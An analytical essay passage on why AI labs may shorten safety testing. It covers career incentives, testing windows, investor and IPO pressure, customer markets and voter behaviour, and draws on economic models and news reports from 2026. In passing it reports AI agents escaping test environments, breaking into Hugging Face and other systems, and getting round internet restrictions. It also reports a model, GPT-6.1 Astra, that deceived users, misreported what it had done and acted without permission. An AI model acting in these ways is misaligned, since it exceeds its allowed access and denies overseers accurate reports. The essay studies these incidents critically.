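where η is the manager's talent, a_t is effort and ε_t is luck. At first nobody knows η, including the manager. Employers see only output, use it to estimate talent, and set the next wage accordingly. The manager therefore works harder in order to look more talented. Employers expect this and allow for it, so the extra effort fools nobody, but a manager who eased off would look worse than the rest.

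The effect is strongest at the start of a career. If talent and luck are equally uncertain at first, the first result gets a weight of 1/2 in employers' new estimate of talent, the second gets 1/3, the fifth 1/6 and the tenth 1/11. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected some mathematical errors in the model but found that the results were qualitatively the same.

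The manager in Holmstrom's model has only one task. If an engineer has two, launches and safety checks, and future employers can see only the launches, then engineers early in their careers have the most to lose from spending a week on checks. This prediction comes from combining the two models, and neither paper tests it.

Career motives can also do good. Holmstrom shows that the effect depends on how closely what builds a person's reputation matches what benefits the firm. If AI companies competed to hire people known for finding dangerous faults, ambitious staff would do more safety checking.

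### Promotion, shares and length of stay

Some safety work is nearly as visible as a launch. David Robinson oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. A published report gives its writers something to show a future employer. Testing models that only a lab's own staff use brings less public credit, so if visibility matters, we would expect labs to test those models less.

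There is some evidence that labs do less safety testing on models they use internally. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI, who said that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing." But labs have other reasons to treat internal models differently. Fewer people can misuse them, and a test of dangerous skills may require staff to turn safeguards off, as OpenAI did in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

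The evidence on promotion is weaker. The leading labs publish little about how they decide promotions, so outsiders can't tell whether delaying a launch for a good reason harms an engineer's career.

Technology companies commonly give staff shares that vest, or become theirs, over several years. This encourages employees to stay, and so to think further ahead. But the shares vest whether or not the employee was careful, and someone about to sell has a reason to avoid bad news until the sale is over.

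It is also unclear how long people stay. The earlier calculation of a manager's impatience assumed an average stay of 40 months, equivalent to 2.5 per cent of managers leaving each month. Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, but people who have resigned are a poor guide to how long everyone else stays. Eastern Eye's *AI safety chief Mrinank Sharma quits Anthropic to study poetry* reports that half of the 12 founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left within about three years of its launch. That is roughly 2 per cent a month, close to the assumed rate, though a dozen founders of one company may not be typical of managers elsewhere.

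### What departing staff have said

Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team working on how to control future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had lost out to products over the previous years (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Robinson made a similar complaint when he left in 2026, writing that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care.

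Robinson's account comes closest to the argument about launches, but he attributes the problem to culture. In the essay quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he describes confident people who expect to solve problems as they arise. Such people might skip a check because they believe it is unnecessary, and a different bonus scheme would not change their minds. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he also felt he should have stayed to push for change, but found this nearly impossible at the company's pace.

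Others described pressures on the whole company. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports his view that the two companies care more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. Giving staff longer horizons would not end that competition. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team at about the same time, accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety." *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) lists the changes he wanted, including minimum safety standards and independent assessments. All of them apply to companies, and none concerns how companies pay or promote their staff.

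Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, said the team constantly faced pressures to "set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). He did not say whether the pressures came from managers, rivals or the staff's own ambitions.

Some people resign from AI labs over issues other than safety checks. Tech Brew (2026) reported that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over advertisements in ChatGPT, which she feared would give the company strong reasons to break its promises to users. Gizmodo linked Caitlin Kalinowski's departure to OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. Fortune (2024) named eight OpenAI researchers who left around the time of Leike's resignation, but we can't infer their reasons from a list of names. A count of all departures would therefore overstate how many people objected to poor testing.

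The complaints, as the press reported them, were about products, rivals, revenue and culture. None of these reports describes someone who lost a bonus or a promotion for insisting on a safety check. The testimony supports the claim that labs prioritize launches over safety, but it provides little evidence about whether personal rewards are the reason.

Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees warned executives about weaknesses in security and testing. Some were worried about security and monitoring before AI agents escaped from test environments. If the report is accurate, ambition did not stop these employees from looking for faults, and the more important question is what the executives did with their warnings.

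### What resignations cannot show

People who resign are not a representative sample of staff. Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers, 20 of whom think it neglects checks. If half of these critics leave in a year but only 5 per cent of the others do, critics will make up 10 of the 14 leavers, or 71 per cent. Anyone who listened only to the leavers would think that most of the team shared this criticism, when only 20 per cent did.

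Until 2024, departing OpenAI employees could keep their vested shares only if they signed a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. Those shares often made up most of their pay, so silence from former staff in those years is not evidence that they were satisfied. The practice became public after the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign.

Money may also affect when people speak. According to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, some readers wanted staff who resign over conscience to disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. One commenter suggested that people find their moral compass once they no longer need to work. This objection is less persuasive in Coxon's case because, according to Rai, Coxon reportedly left about two months before his Anthropic shares were due to vest. A critic's wealth also doesn't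 make the criticism false. If only people who have sold their shares feel free to speak, that would support the idea that shares keep others quiet.

Statements from people who still work at a lab avoid part of the selection problem. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's view. Huamani puts the number at two, so this is a small group of volunteers. An anonymous survey of all safety staff would be better evidence, as would promotion rates for evaluators and product engineers with similar experience.

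### Standing gained from safety work

Many people join AI labs to work on safety, and some become highly respected for it. When Sharma left, Ethan Perez, an AI safety leader at Anthropic, told The Telegraph that Sharma's work had been critical to improving safety at Anthropic and other labs. Safety experience can also lead to other jobs, as when Benton moved to the evaluation organisation METR. These cases weaken the claim that safety work harms careers, but they are less relevant to engineers who mainly build products and must also find time for checks.

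Safety researchers also face a multitask problem, because a new testing method or a striking example of misbehaviour makes a good publication, while a routine check that finds nothing does not. A lab could therefore reward safety research generously and still have too few people repeating old tests on each new model.

Concern about safety extends beyond specialists. In July 2026, employees of several leading labs published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Nolan (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatures by the day after publication, including those of senior executives. Willison (2026) later reported 1,324 and listed Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the signers.

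The open letter from frontier lab employees is some evidence that voicing concern about speed does not ruin a career, but it asked for government help with a possible future slowdown and did not require anyone to postpone a launch. Signing it was probably safe, at least at OpenAI. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company says that AI development may one day speed up so much that the world will need to pace it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) argues that each lab would gain from joint restraint but fears acting alone. The letter is therefore better evidence of competition between companies than of how any one of them rewards its staff.

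Employees can also do more than sign letters, since a large group that wanted more time for testing would have some power to demand it. When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in late 2023, pressure from staff and investors brought him back within five days, according to Fortune (2025).

Managers can move staff to less visible work without changing their bonuses. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, though this is not the same as testing a model for danger. If the engineers' next promotion still depends on products, they will have a reason to return to product work as soon as they can.

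### Remedies aimed at individuals

One remedy is to defer part of a manager's bonus for several years and cancel it if a model causes a serious accident in that time. Suppose a lab defers $500,000 for five years. A check that lowers the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points then protects $10,000 of the manager's money on average (0.02 × $500,000). If the check delays a launch and costs the manager a $50,000 launch bonus, the manager will still skip it.

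The lab would have to hold back $2.5m to offset the launch bonus. Cutting the bonus below $10,000 would be much cheaper. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue more generally that an employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by weakening the rewards for competing tasks. The second method has a clear advantage when the results of checks are so hard to measure.

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators in Britain and the European Union required banks to defer part of senior staff's bonuses and to make some of the money recoverable. It is hard to tell how far this made bankers more careful, because banks also faced stricter capital requirements in the same period. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because a bad loan usually shows up in a bank's accounts, while an AI accident may hurt people who have no connection with the lab, and investigators may not be able to trace it to one manager's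 decision. Deferral also offers little protection against a catastrophe that destroys the company, since deferred shares would then be worthless whoever was at fault.

Microsoft tried a more direct approach in 2024. After serious breaches of its systems, it announced that part of its senior executives' pay would depend on progress towards security goals. Security therefore affects their pay even if no accident has happened. The weakness is that somebody has to choose the goals, and executives might concentrate on milestones that are easy to verify and neglect faults that nobody has listed. That would recreate the multitask problem within security. Even if Microsoft's security improved afterwards, the pay scheme may not be the cause, because the company was running a large security programme at the same time.

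The theory more directly supports separate jobs for builders and evaluators. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and use strong incentives only for the first. At an AI lab, product engineers could still earn bonuses for launches, while evaluators would receive a fixed salary and report to someone who isn't responsible for launches.

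Labs already have separate safety teams, but this remedy has limits. Sharma led one and still complained of pressure. After the two leaders of Leike's team left, OpenAI disbanded it and said it would redistribute the work. A separate team protects evaluators' time, but the executives above it can still ignore its findings or close it down.

Whistleblower protection addresses a different problem, the risk that someone who reports a danger will lose their job or shares. The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports complaints from current and former staff of the two companies that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside. California's SB 53 now protects some staff who report serious risks to the authorities or to certain people within the company. Such protection makes it safer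 to report a known danger, but it doesn't give staff more time to look for one.

It is also unclear how far protection should extend. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers for mishandling confidential information. They had reportedly given some of it to an outside AI safety organisation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that the original report did not connect the dismissals with that work.

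The three safety researchers fired by OpenAI warned in an open letter that their dismissal could discourage others from speaking openly about risks. OpenAI replied that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Joshua Achiam, a former OpenAI employee, argued that the kind of information the three had shared matters a great deal. Without knowing that, outsiders can't judge whether the company fired them for warning about risks or for an ordinary leak. Colleagues who also don't know may decide it is safer to tell outside evaluators less.

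## Release schedules, investors and customers

An engineer with every reason to test carefully can still run out of time once the company has set a release date. The testing window is the time evaluators have with a model before a release or another decision that depends on their findings. Testing comes late in development, so most schedule changes alter the length of this window. Suppose a lab plans to finish training a model on 1 June and release it on 13 July, which leaves six weeks for tests. If training runs two weeks late and the lab then moves the release three weeks earlier in response to a rival's launch, the evaluators have one week left, even though nobody decided to cut testing that much.

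Evaluators are less likely to find a dangerous fault in a shorter testing period. If a fault takes them 20 working days to find on average, and they are equally likely to find it on any day they are still looking, their chance of finding it within d working days is 1 − e^(−d/20). This chance is 14 per cent in three days, 53 per cent in three working weeks and more than 99 per cent in six months.

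In the earlier example, an untested system had a 5 per cent chance of an accident that would cost the lab $2bn, and the lab repaired four out of five of the faults it found. A three-week check would be worth about $42m to a patient lab, and a three-day check about $11m. A manager who has already accepted a short testing window therefore has less reason to pay for the test at all.

### How short the windows are

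In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving safety evaluators only days, sometimes less than a week, to test its new models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. According to City AM's summary of that report, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, some OpenAI researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. City AM links the shorter testing to competition with Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI replied that it still prioritised safety, through automated tools and tests on "near final" models.

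The testers who told Axios in July 2026 that they now get days instead of weeks also complained that researchers often have to share a single point of access to a model with other testers and soon reach a limit on requests. For example, if a developer allows 10,000 requests a day and five testers share them equally, each tester can send 6,000 in three days. If an AI agent needs 50 requests for each attempt at a task and the tester wants eight attempts per task, 6,000 requests cover only 15 tasks.

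Most of the people making these claims are unnamed. Exceptions include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, in the 2025 coverage, and Lawrence Chan and Chris Canal in Axios' report. People who test models for a living would benefit from longer contracts, which is a reason to give their complaints a little less weight. But they also depend on developers' goodwill for access, so some may complain less than they would like to.

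Neither City AM nor Axios lists the dates when testing of each model began and ended. The six months for GPT-4 and the few days for later models may not measure the same thing, since work on a model before its release can include much more than one tester's access to it. GPT-4 may also have been an unusually slow release. The two accounts make it likely that some testing windows have become very short, but they don't give an average or show how many faults testers missed as a result.

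### Whether automation makes up for lost time

OpenAI's reply implies that automated tests can do in days what once took months. This is plausible for a fixed set of questions, which a developer with enough computers can run all at once. But an evaluation also requires people to read transcripts, investigate odd results and design follow-up tests. If a 30-day evaluation consists of 20 days of test runs and 10 days of this other work, making the runs ten times faster shortens it to 12 days. Even if the runs were instant, the other work would still take twice as long as a five-day window allows. Language models can do some of the reading, but someone then has to check for what they missed.

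Red-teaming is harder to speed up because each attack builds on the last, so ten teams working for one day may not find what one team would find in ten days. Outside testers gain even less from automation if a limit on requests keeps them from running many tests at once.

A better argument for short windows is that a developer can test a model throughout its training, which leaves less to do at the end. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of the evaluation company Apollo Research, wants testing to start earlier for another reason. In a post quoted by Axios, he argues that a capable and misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) could do harm before release, during training or internal tests. If outsiders tested models during training, the number of days before a release would be a poor measure of how much testing took place. However, a model may change between the last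 thorough test and the release, and tests on "near final" models don't rule this out.

A developer could settle much of this by giving one group of evaluators three days with a model and the best automated tools, giving another group six weeks, and comparing the faults they found. Without such results, OpenAI's claim is reasonable for some tests and unproven for the rest.

### How rational investors can encourage short-sighted managers

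Pressure to release by a certain date can come from investors as well as from a rival's launch. Investors can create this pressure even if they care about more than the next quarter. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, models investors who are rational and value all of a company's future profits. They see its current profit but not how its managers produced it. A high current profit raises the share price because it is usually a sign of lasting strength. Managers can increase current profit by borrowing from later profits, but this reduces later profits by more than it adds now.

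A safety check suits this description well. The following numbers are invented and simplify Stein's model. If managers skip b million dollars' worth of checks this year, profit rises by b, but the company later loses b + b²/100. Investors add $4 to the value of the company for every $1 of unexpected profit. The managers give a weight of 1/5 to today's share price and 4/5 to the company's long-run value. They skip checks until the gain from one more dollar equals the loss:

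1/5 × 4 = 4/5 × 2b/100, so b = 50

The managers skip $50m of checks, and the company ends up $25m worse off (50²/100). Investors know that managers in this position skip checks, so they expect the extra $50m and ignore it when they value the company. As a result, the share price does not rise.

The managers would still lose by running all the checks. Profit would be $50m lower than investors expected, and the company's market value would fall by $200m. To the managers, that fall counts as a $40m loss (1/5 × $200m), while the $25m the company would save counts as a gain of only $20m (4/5 × $25m).

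If managers gave today's share price a weight of 1/10, they would skip about $22m of checks and the company would lose about $5m. Managers give the share price more weight when they plan to sell shares soon, when the company is about to issue new ones, or when a low price would invite a takeover.

The pressure also depends on investors not seeing what managers cut. If a company published reliable figures on its safety checks, a manager could report a lower profit and show where the money went. Anthropic's draft prospectus contained no figure for safety research.

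Research on other industries gives Stein's argument some support. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed more than 400 finance executives. About 80 per cent said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet a profit target. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compared companies that listed their shares with companies that applied to list but withdrew. The quality of the listed companies' own inventions declined, partly because skilled inventors left. Neither study covered AI labs or safety checks.

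### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The sale raised a record $81.3bn (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), so each 1 per cent on the share price was worth about $800m in proceeds. Few safety checks cost that much. If a delay just before the sale had made investors doubt the company's growth, the lower share price could have cost the company far more than the delay itself.

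Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If a model earns money evenly for six months until a rival overtakes it, a one-month delay loses a sixth of its revenue. If it earned money for three years, the same delay would lose only a thirty-sixth. The real loss is probably smaller than a sixth, because customers may keep paying for the older model while they wait. Anthropic has also committed to paying at least $417bn for chips and servers, whether or not its next model is ready.

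Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, Yeni Şafak reports. It also acknowledged that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. These warnings accurately describe the pressure to shorten testing, but they don't show that Anthropic has done so. Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a critique of the prospectus, thezvi argues that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

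Anthropic has some protection from its shareholders. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance their interests against the responsible development of AI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that this could lead some investors to value the shares at less. According to thezvi, the founders also hold a special class of share that lets them largely run the company. A takeover is therefore not much of a threat, which removes one of the reasons managers care about the current share price in Stein's model. This control allows the founders to be patient, but their own wealth still gives them a reason to care about the price. Dario Amodei and six other co-founders own about 10 per cent of the company, worth nearly $150bn at the listing price.

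On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe, and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* also reports his argument that the sale made the company financially better able to keep this promise. He has a point, since a company with plenty of cash can survive a late release more easily than one that is about to run out.

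Anthropic has not promised to slow down AI development on its own, according to thezvi, and Semafor reported in February that the company had dropped an earlier pledge to pause without adequate safeguards. It is too soon to tell whether the listing has changed how Anthropic tests its models. The best evidence would come from comparing its testing windows and spending on checks before and after November 2026, and comparing both with those of a lab that stayed private.

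### OpenAI's preparations

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026. Three months later Sam Altman ruled out going public that year, telling Fortune that "given everything happening with safety, right now would be an ill-advised moment". *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) adds that the company had set no public date. Altman said OpenAI had work to do on safety and on cooperation with governments, and that he was "happy to be able to do that as a private company" (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*).

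Altman's remark suggests that he expected public shareholders to make this work harder, as Stein's model would predict. He may have had other reasons to wait. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI first wanted to see how the market received Anthropic's shares.

On 3 December OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff to prepare to operate as a public company and made revenue the company's most important business measure, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that he called two years an extremely long time in AI and wanted most projects to have shorter timelines, such as six months. This is unusually direct evidence that a company is shortening its planning horizon as it prepares to list.

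The change's effect on safety checks is less clear. Brockman's new measure is "time-discounted revenue", which converts the revenue a company expects in future into its value today. In principle, a check that protects next year's sales counts towards it, but somebody has to estimate how much revenue the check will save, while a new product comes with a sales forecast. This is the multitask problem again, applied to a whole company instead of one engineer. Harm to people who are not customers doesn't count unless it eventually reduces OpenAI's sales.

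A six-month limit would leave ample time to test a model before release. It would be a bigger obstacle to research on better testing methods, which may take years and earn nothing directly. But Brockman made exceptions for long-term investments, including using AI to develop drugs. In the memo, he also told staff to resist pressures that "get in the way of the mission" and to "thread safety and security through everything we do", and he did not order anyone to test less.

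OpenAI's finances are another possible reason for the memo, apart from the listing. Its annualised revenue was $50bn at the end of November, nearly 20 per cent below its internal target, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026) cites a report that the company was on course to use up $45bn of cash in 2026, about 80 per cent more than it had forecast in February. A company in that position would want more sales soon even if it never intended to list.

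### When customers pay for safety

Pressure to increase sales can also favour safety if customers avoid dangerous products. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which one company supplies a language model and several competing businesses build products on it, such as travel agencies with chatbots. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses some of its reputation or pays a penalty, but the supplier suffers no direct loss. The agency and the supplier can both make the chatbot safer by collecting data and training it further. Red-teaming is one way to collect the data, so Tsoy's analysis covers some safety checks along with much other safety work.

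The supplier invests in safety first and then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies add safety training of their own and compete for customers. Having fewer accidents lowers an agency's costs, which lets it sell more, and some of the extra sales come from its rivals. The agency gains from those sales but the industry as a whole does not, so each agency invests more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. Competition raises safety investment here, rather than lowering it as in a race to be first, because an accident hurts the sales of the business responsible for it.

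The size of the effect depends on the number of businesses, m, and on how similar their products are, γ, which runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. A cut in one business's costs is worth more to that business than to the industry by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

With five agencies and γ = 0.5, the factor is 3.5/1.5, or about 2.3. If doubling the safety data halves the number of accidents, the best amount of data rises with the square root of this factor, so each agency aims for about 53 per cent more than the level that maximizes industry profit.

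That may not be enough for the public. Tsoy also calculates the level that maximizes "market welfare", which is industry profit plus consumers' benefits from the product. In the same example, the agencies fall about 3 per cent short of that level. Stronger competition could push them above it, but they might still invest too little, because market welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers.

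The supplier's safety work helps all the agencies, but it earns a return only through the fees they pay. The supplier negotiates those fees after spending the money, and the agencies bargain over the gain without repaying its costs. The agencies would be better off if they jointly paid the supplier to do more of this work, but separate negotiations don't achieve this.

Suppose bargaining gives the supplier half of the gain, the agencies pay by subscription and still do some safety training themselves, and the supplier needs four times as much data to double its usefulness to them. Then the supplier will collect only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry (0.5² = 0.25). Tsoy says only that the supplier "may" underinvest, because it can collect more than is best for the industry when the agencies do no safety training of their own.

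OpenAI and Anthropic are suppliers in this sense, so the more encouraging half of Tsoy's result applies mainly to their customers. It could still affect the labs if large customers insist on evidence of testing before signing contracts. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* that business customers now provide most of OpenAI's revenue. A business customer such as a bank is better able than a private user to ask for test results.

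However, customers can only reward safety they can observe. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares the AI industry to Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. Boeing's customers were airlines, which know far more about aircraft than most companies know about AI.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers errors that become rarer as the supplier or the agencies add training data. He also assumes a single supplier, which faces no pressure in the model to release early. Rivals can also affect each other's reputations. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any leading lab could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation. If so, a careful lab bears some of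 the harm caused by a careless one, and customers punish carelessness less than they would if each lab's reputation were separate.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

Labs stopped profitable work for safety reasons several times in August and September 2026, so short horizons and competition do not always decide the outcome.

| Date in 2026 | What the company did or announced | What led to it |
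|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI paused internal work on its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stricter controls | It could not rule out that the model had reached its "critical" level of danger in cybersecurity |
| 18 August | OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July |
| 31 August | Anthropic said it had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and had paused riskier training for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests |
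| By 25 September | OpenAI paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An agent had got round its internet restrictions |
| 28 September | The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had done badly in internal safety tests |

Reuters reported the first of these steps in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), and Axios reported the second in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, linked the late September pause to an agent that had used a gap in OpenAI's restrictions to question a public chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government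 websites.

The second, third and fourth rows of the table describe reactions to failures that had already happened. These reactions don't prove a short horizon, because a patient company would also stop after an escape, having learned that its isolation was weaker than it thought, while an impatient one might stop to calm customers, investors and politicians. Foresight would have meant building better isolation before the first escape, and both companies were too late for that.

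OpenAI's decision of 7 August looks more like foresight, since it was based on what GPT-6 Astra might be able to do rather than on damage the model had caused. But less than three weeks earlier, the company had discovered that its own agents were probably behind the Hugging Face attack, so it is hard to say what it would have decided if the attack had not happened.

A pause may also reduce the number of safety checks. Anthropic's pause extended to outside cybersecurity evaluations, because the tests had become dangerous. That was probably sensible, but for several weeks outsiders learned less about what its models could do.

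### Why OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was more deceptive and was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also carried out tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. The company said GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models whose training it had paused.

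OpenAI found these faults in its own tests and acted before the public release, which makes this the strongest example of foresight among the five cases. It also shows that a quick series of tests can be useful, because the results from GPT-6 Astra, released less than a month earlier, gave evaluators a baseline for the new model.

According to thezvi, Altman told CNBC that the decision was part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. No company wants to pay for an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. If that was the reason, OpenAI did not have to choose between safety and sales. The case would then support the argument that markets reward safety when a fault affects the customer, but we could learn little from it about faults that mainly endanger other people.

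OpenAI also had relatively little to lose by skipping the release at the time. Sales had surged after the launch of GPT-6 in September, and OpenAI hoped to train the same underlying model further for later versions. After that summer's break-ins, another incident would have been especially embarrassing. Foresight, recent incidents and poor quality could each have led OpenAI to skip the release, and it may have acted for all three reasons.

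The decision to cancel the release may look more expensive to OpenAI now. People familiar with the company said the mixed reception of its next model, GPT-6.2, was a large part of why revenue stalled in October and November. They did not blame the cancelled release, but OpenAI's managers have now seen how a weak autumn hurts sales, and Brockman has told them to put revenue first. It would be a better test of their patience if internal tests showed, a few weeks before the company sold its shares, that a model customers loved was dangerous to other people.

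## What voters reward in American states

Most American governors serve four-year terms. Voters can see a new data centre, a tax cut or a relief payment after a flood, but they cannot see an accident that was prevented. If they reward only what they can see by polling day, a governor who wants re-election has reason to spend little on testing AI and to postpone rules that might drive companies away. Officials who depend on their superiors for promotion, as in China, face different incentives.

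The closest evidence comes from natural disasters, for which researchers have long records of both public spending and votes.

### Votes for relief and votes for preparedness

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with the results of five presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004, in more than 3,000 American counties. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. In simplified form, their model is

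V = β₁D + β₂R + β₃P + β₄V₋₁ + county effect + year effect + error

V is the share of a county's vote that went to the president's party, and V₋₁ is that party's share at the previous election. D, R and P are disaster damage, relief spending and preparedness spending in the three years before the election, each measured as the natural logarithm of one plus dollars per person. The county effect accounts for lasting local features, such as being on a flood plain, and the year effect accounts for national conditions, such as a recession. The model therefore tests whether the president's party did better than usual in a county when the county received more money than usual.

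Relief spending won votes for the president's party. The estimate of β₂ was 0.454, so raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.77 percentage points (0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2)). An extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. The estimate for preparedness spending was −0.136, with a standard error of 0.104, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Presidents seem to have responded to what voters reward. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05bn a year on relief and $195m on preparedness. Counties also received 1.8 per cent more relief for each extra percentage point of the vote they had given the president at the previous election, but preparedness spending showed no such pattern.

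The neglected spending prevented far more damage than it cost. Healy and Malhotra found that 1 per cent more preparedness spending over two election cycles led to about 0.105 per cent less damage in the next. One per cent of preparedness spending was $6.7m, and 0.105 per cent of the average damage of $47bn was $49.4m. Each dollar therefore prevented about $7 of damage within one cycle, and about $15 over the life of the project. These are averages, and the next project would probably prevent less, because governments tend to start with the most urgent ones.

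Despite the paper's title, its tests give little support to short-sightedness as the explanation. Spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, so voters weren't just rewarding the latest payment. Even preparedness projects that started and finished within one presidential term won no votes. The effect depended on who received the money. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, did not. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward protection they received personally.

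These tests do not rule out every kind of impatience. A voter could value this year's relief and last year's equally but still see no reason to build a levee, because they don't care about benefits that come after the next election.

The findings also concern presidents. Healy and Malhotra found that voters did not significantly reward governors for either kind of federal spending. A governor who spends the state's own money on prevention might do better or worse.

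Voters sometimes demand prevention, usually after a widely seen disaster. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of voters there called flood protection their top concern. If AI follows the same pattern, legislators had a short period after the break-ins of summer 2026 when testing rules were popular.

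### Why sensible voters might distrust prevention

Voters can discourage prevention even if they are patient and know that their government does too little of it. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, model fully rational voters who don't know politicians' motives. These voters are certain that incumbents spend less on disaster prevention than would be good for voters, but they re-elect incumbents at very high rates and would punish one who spent more.

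To see how this could happen, suppose 70 per cent of politicians want to protect the public and 30 per cent want to steer contracts to their friends (all numbers here are invented). The first group proposes a large prevention budget one time in five, when they see a real need. The second group proposes a large budget three times in five.

A voter who sees a large budget should conclude that the politician has only a 44 per cent chance of being honest (0.14 out of 0.32). After a small budget, the chance is 82 per cent (0.56 out of 0.68). An unknown challenger has a 70 per cent chance of being honest, so the voter should replace a politician who proposes a large budget and keep one who proposes a small budget. Honest politicians who understand this will propose large budgets less often, which makes a large budget look even more suspicious.

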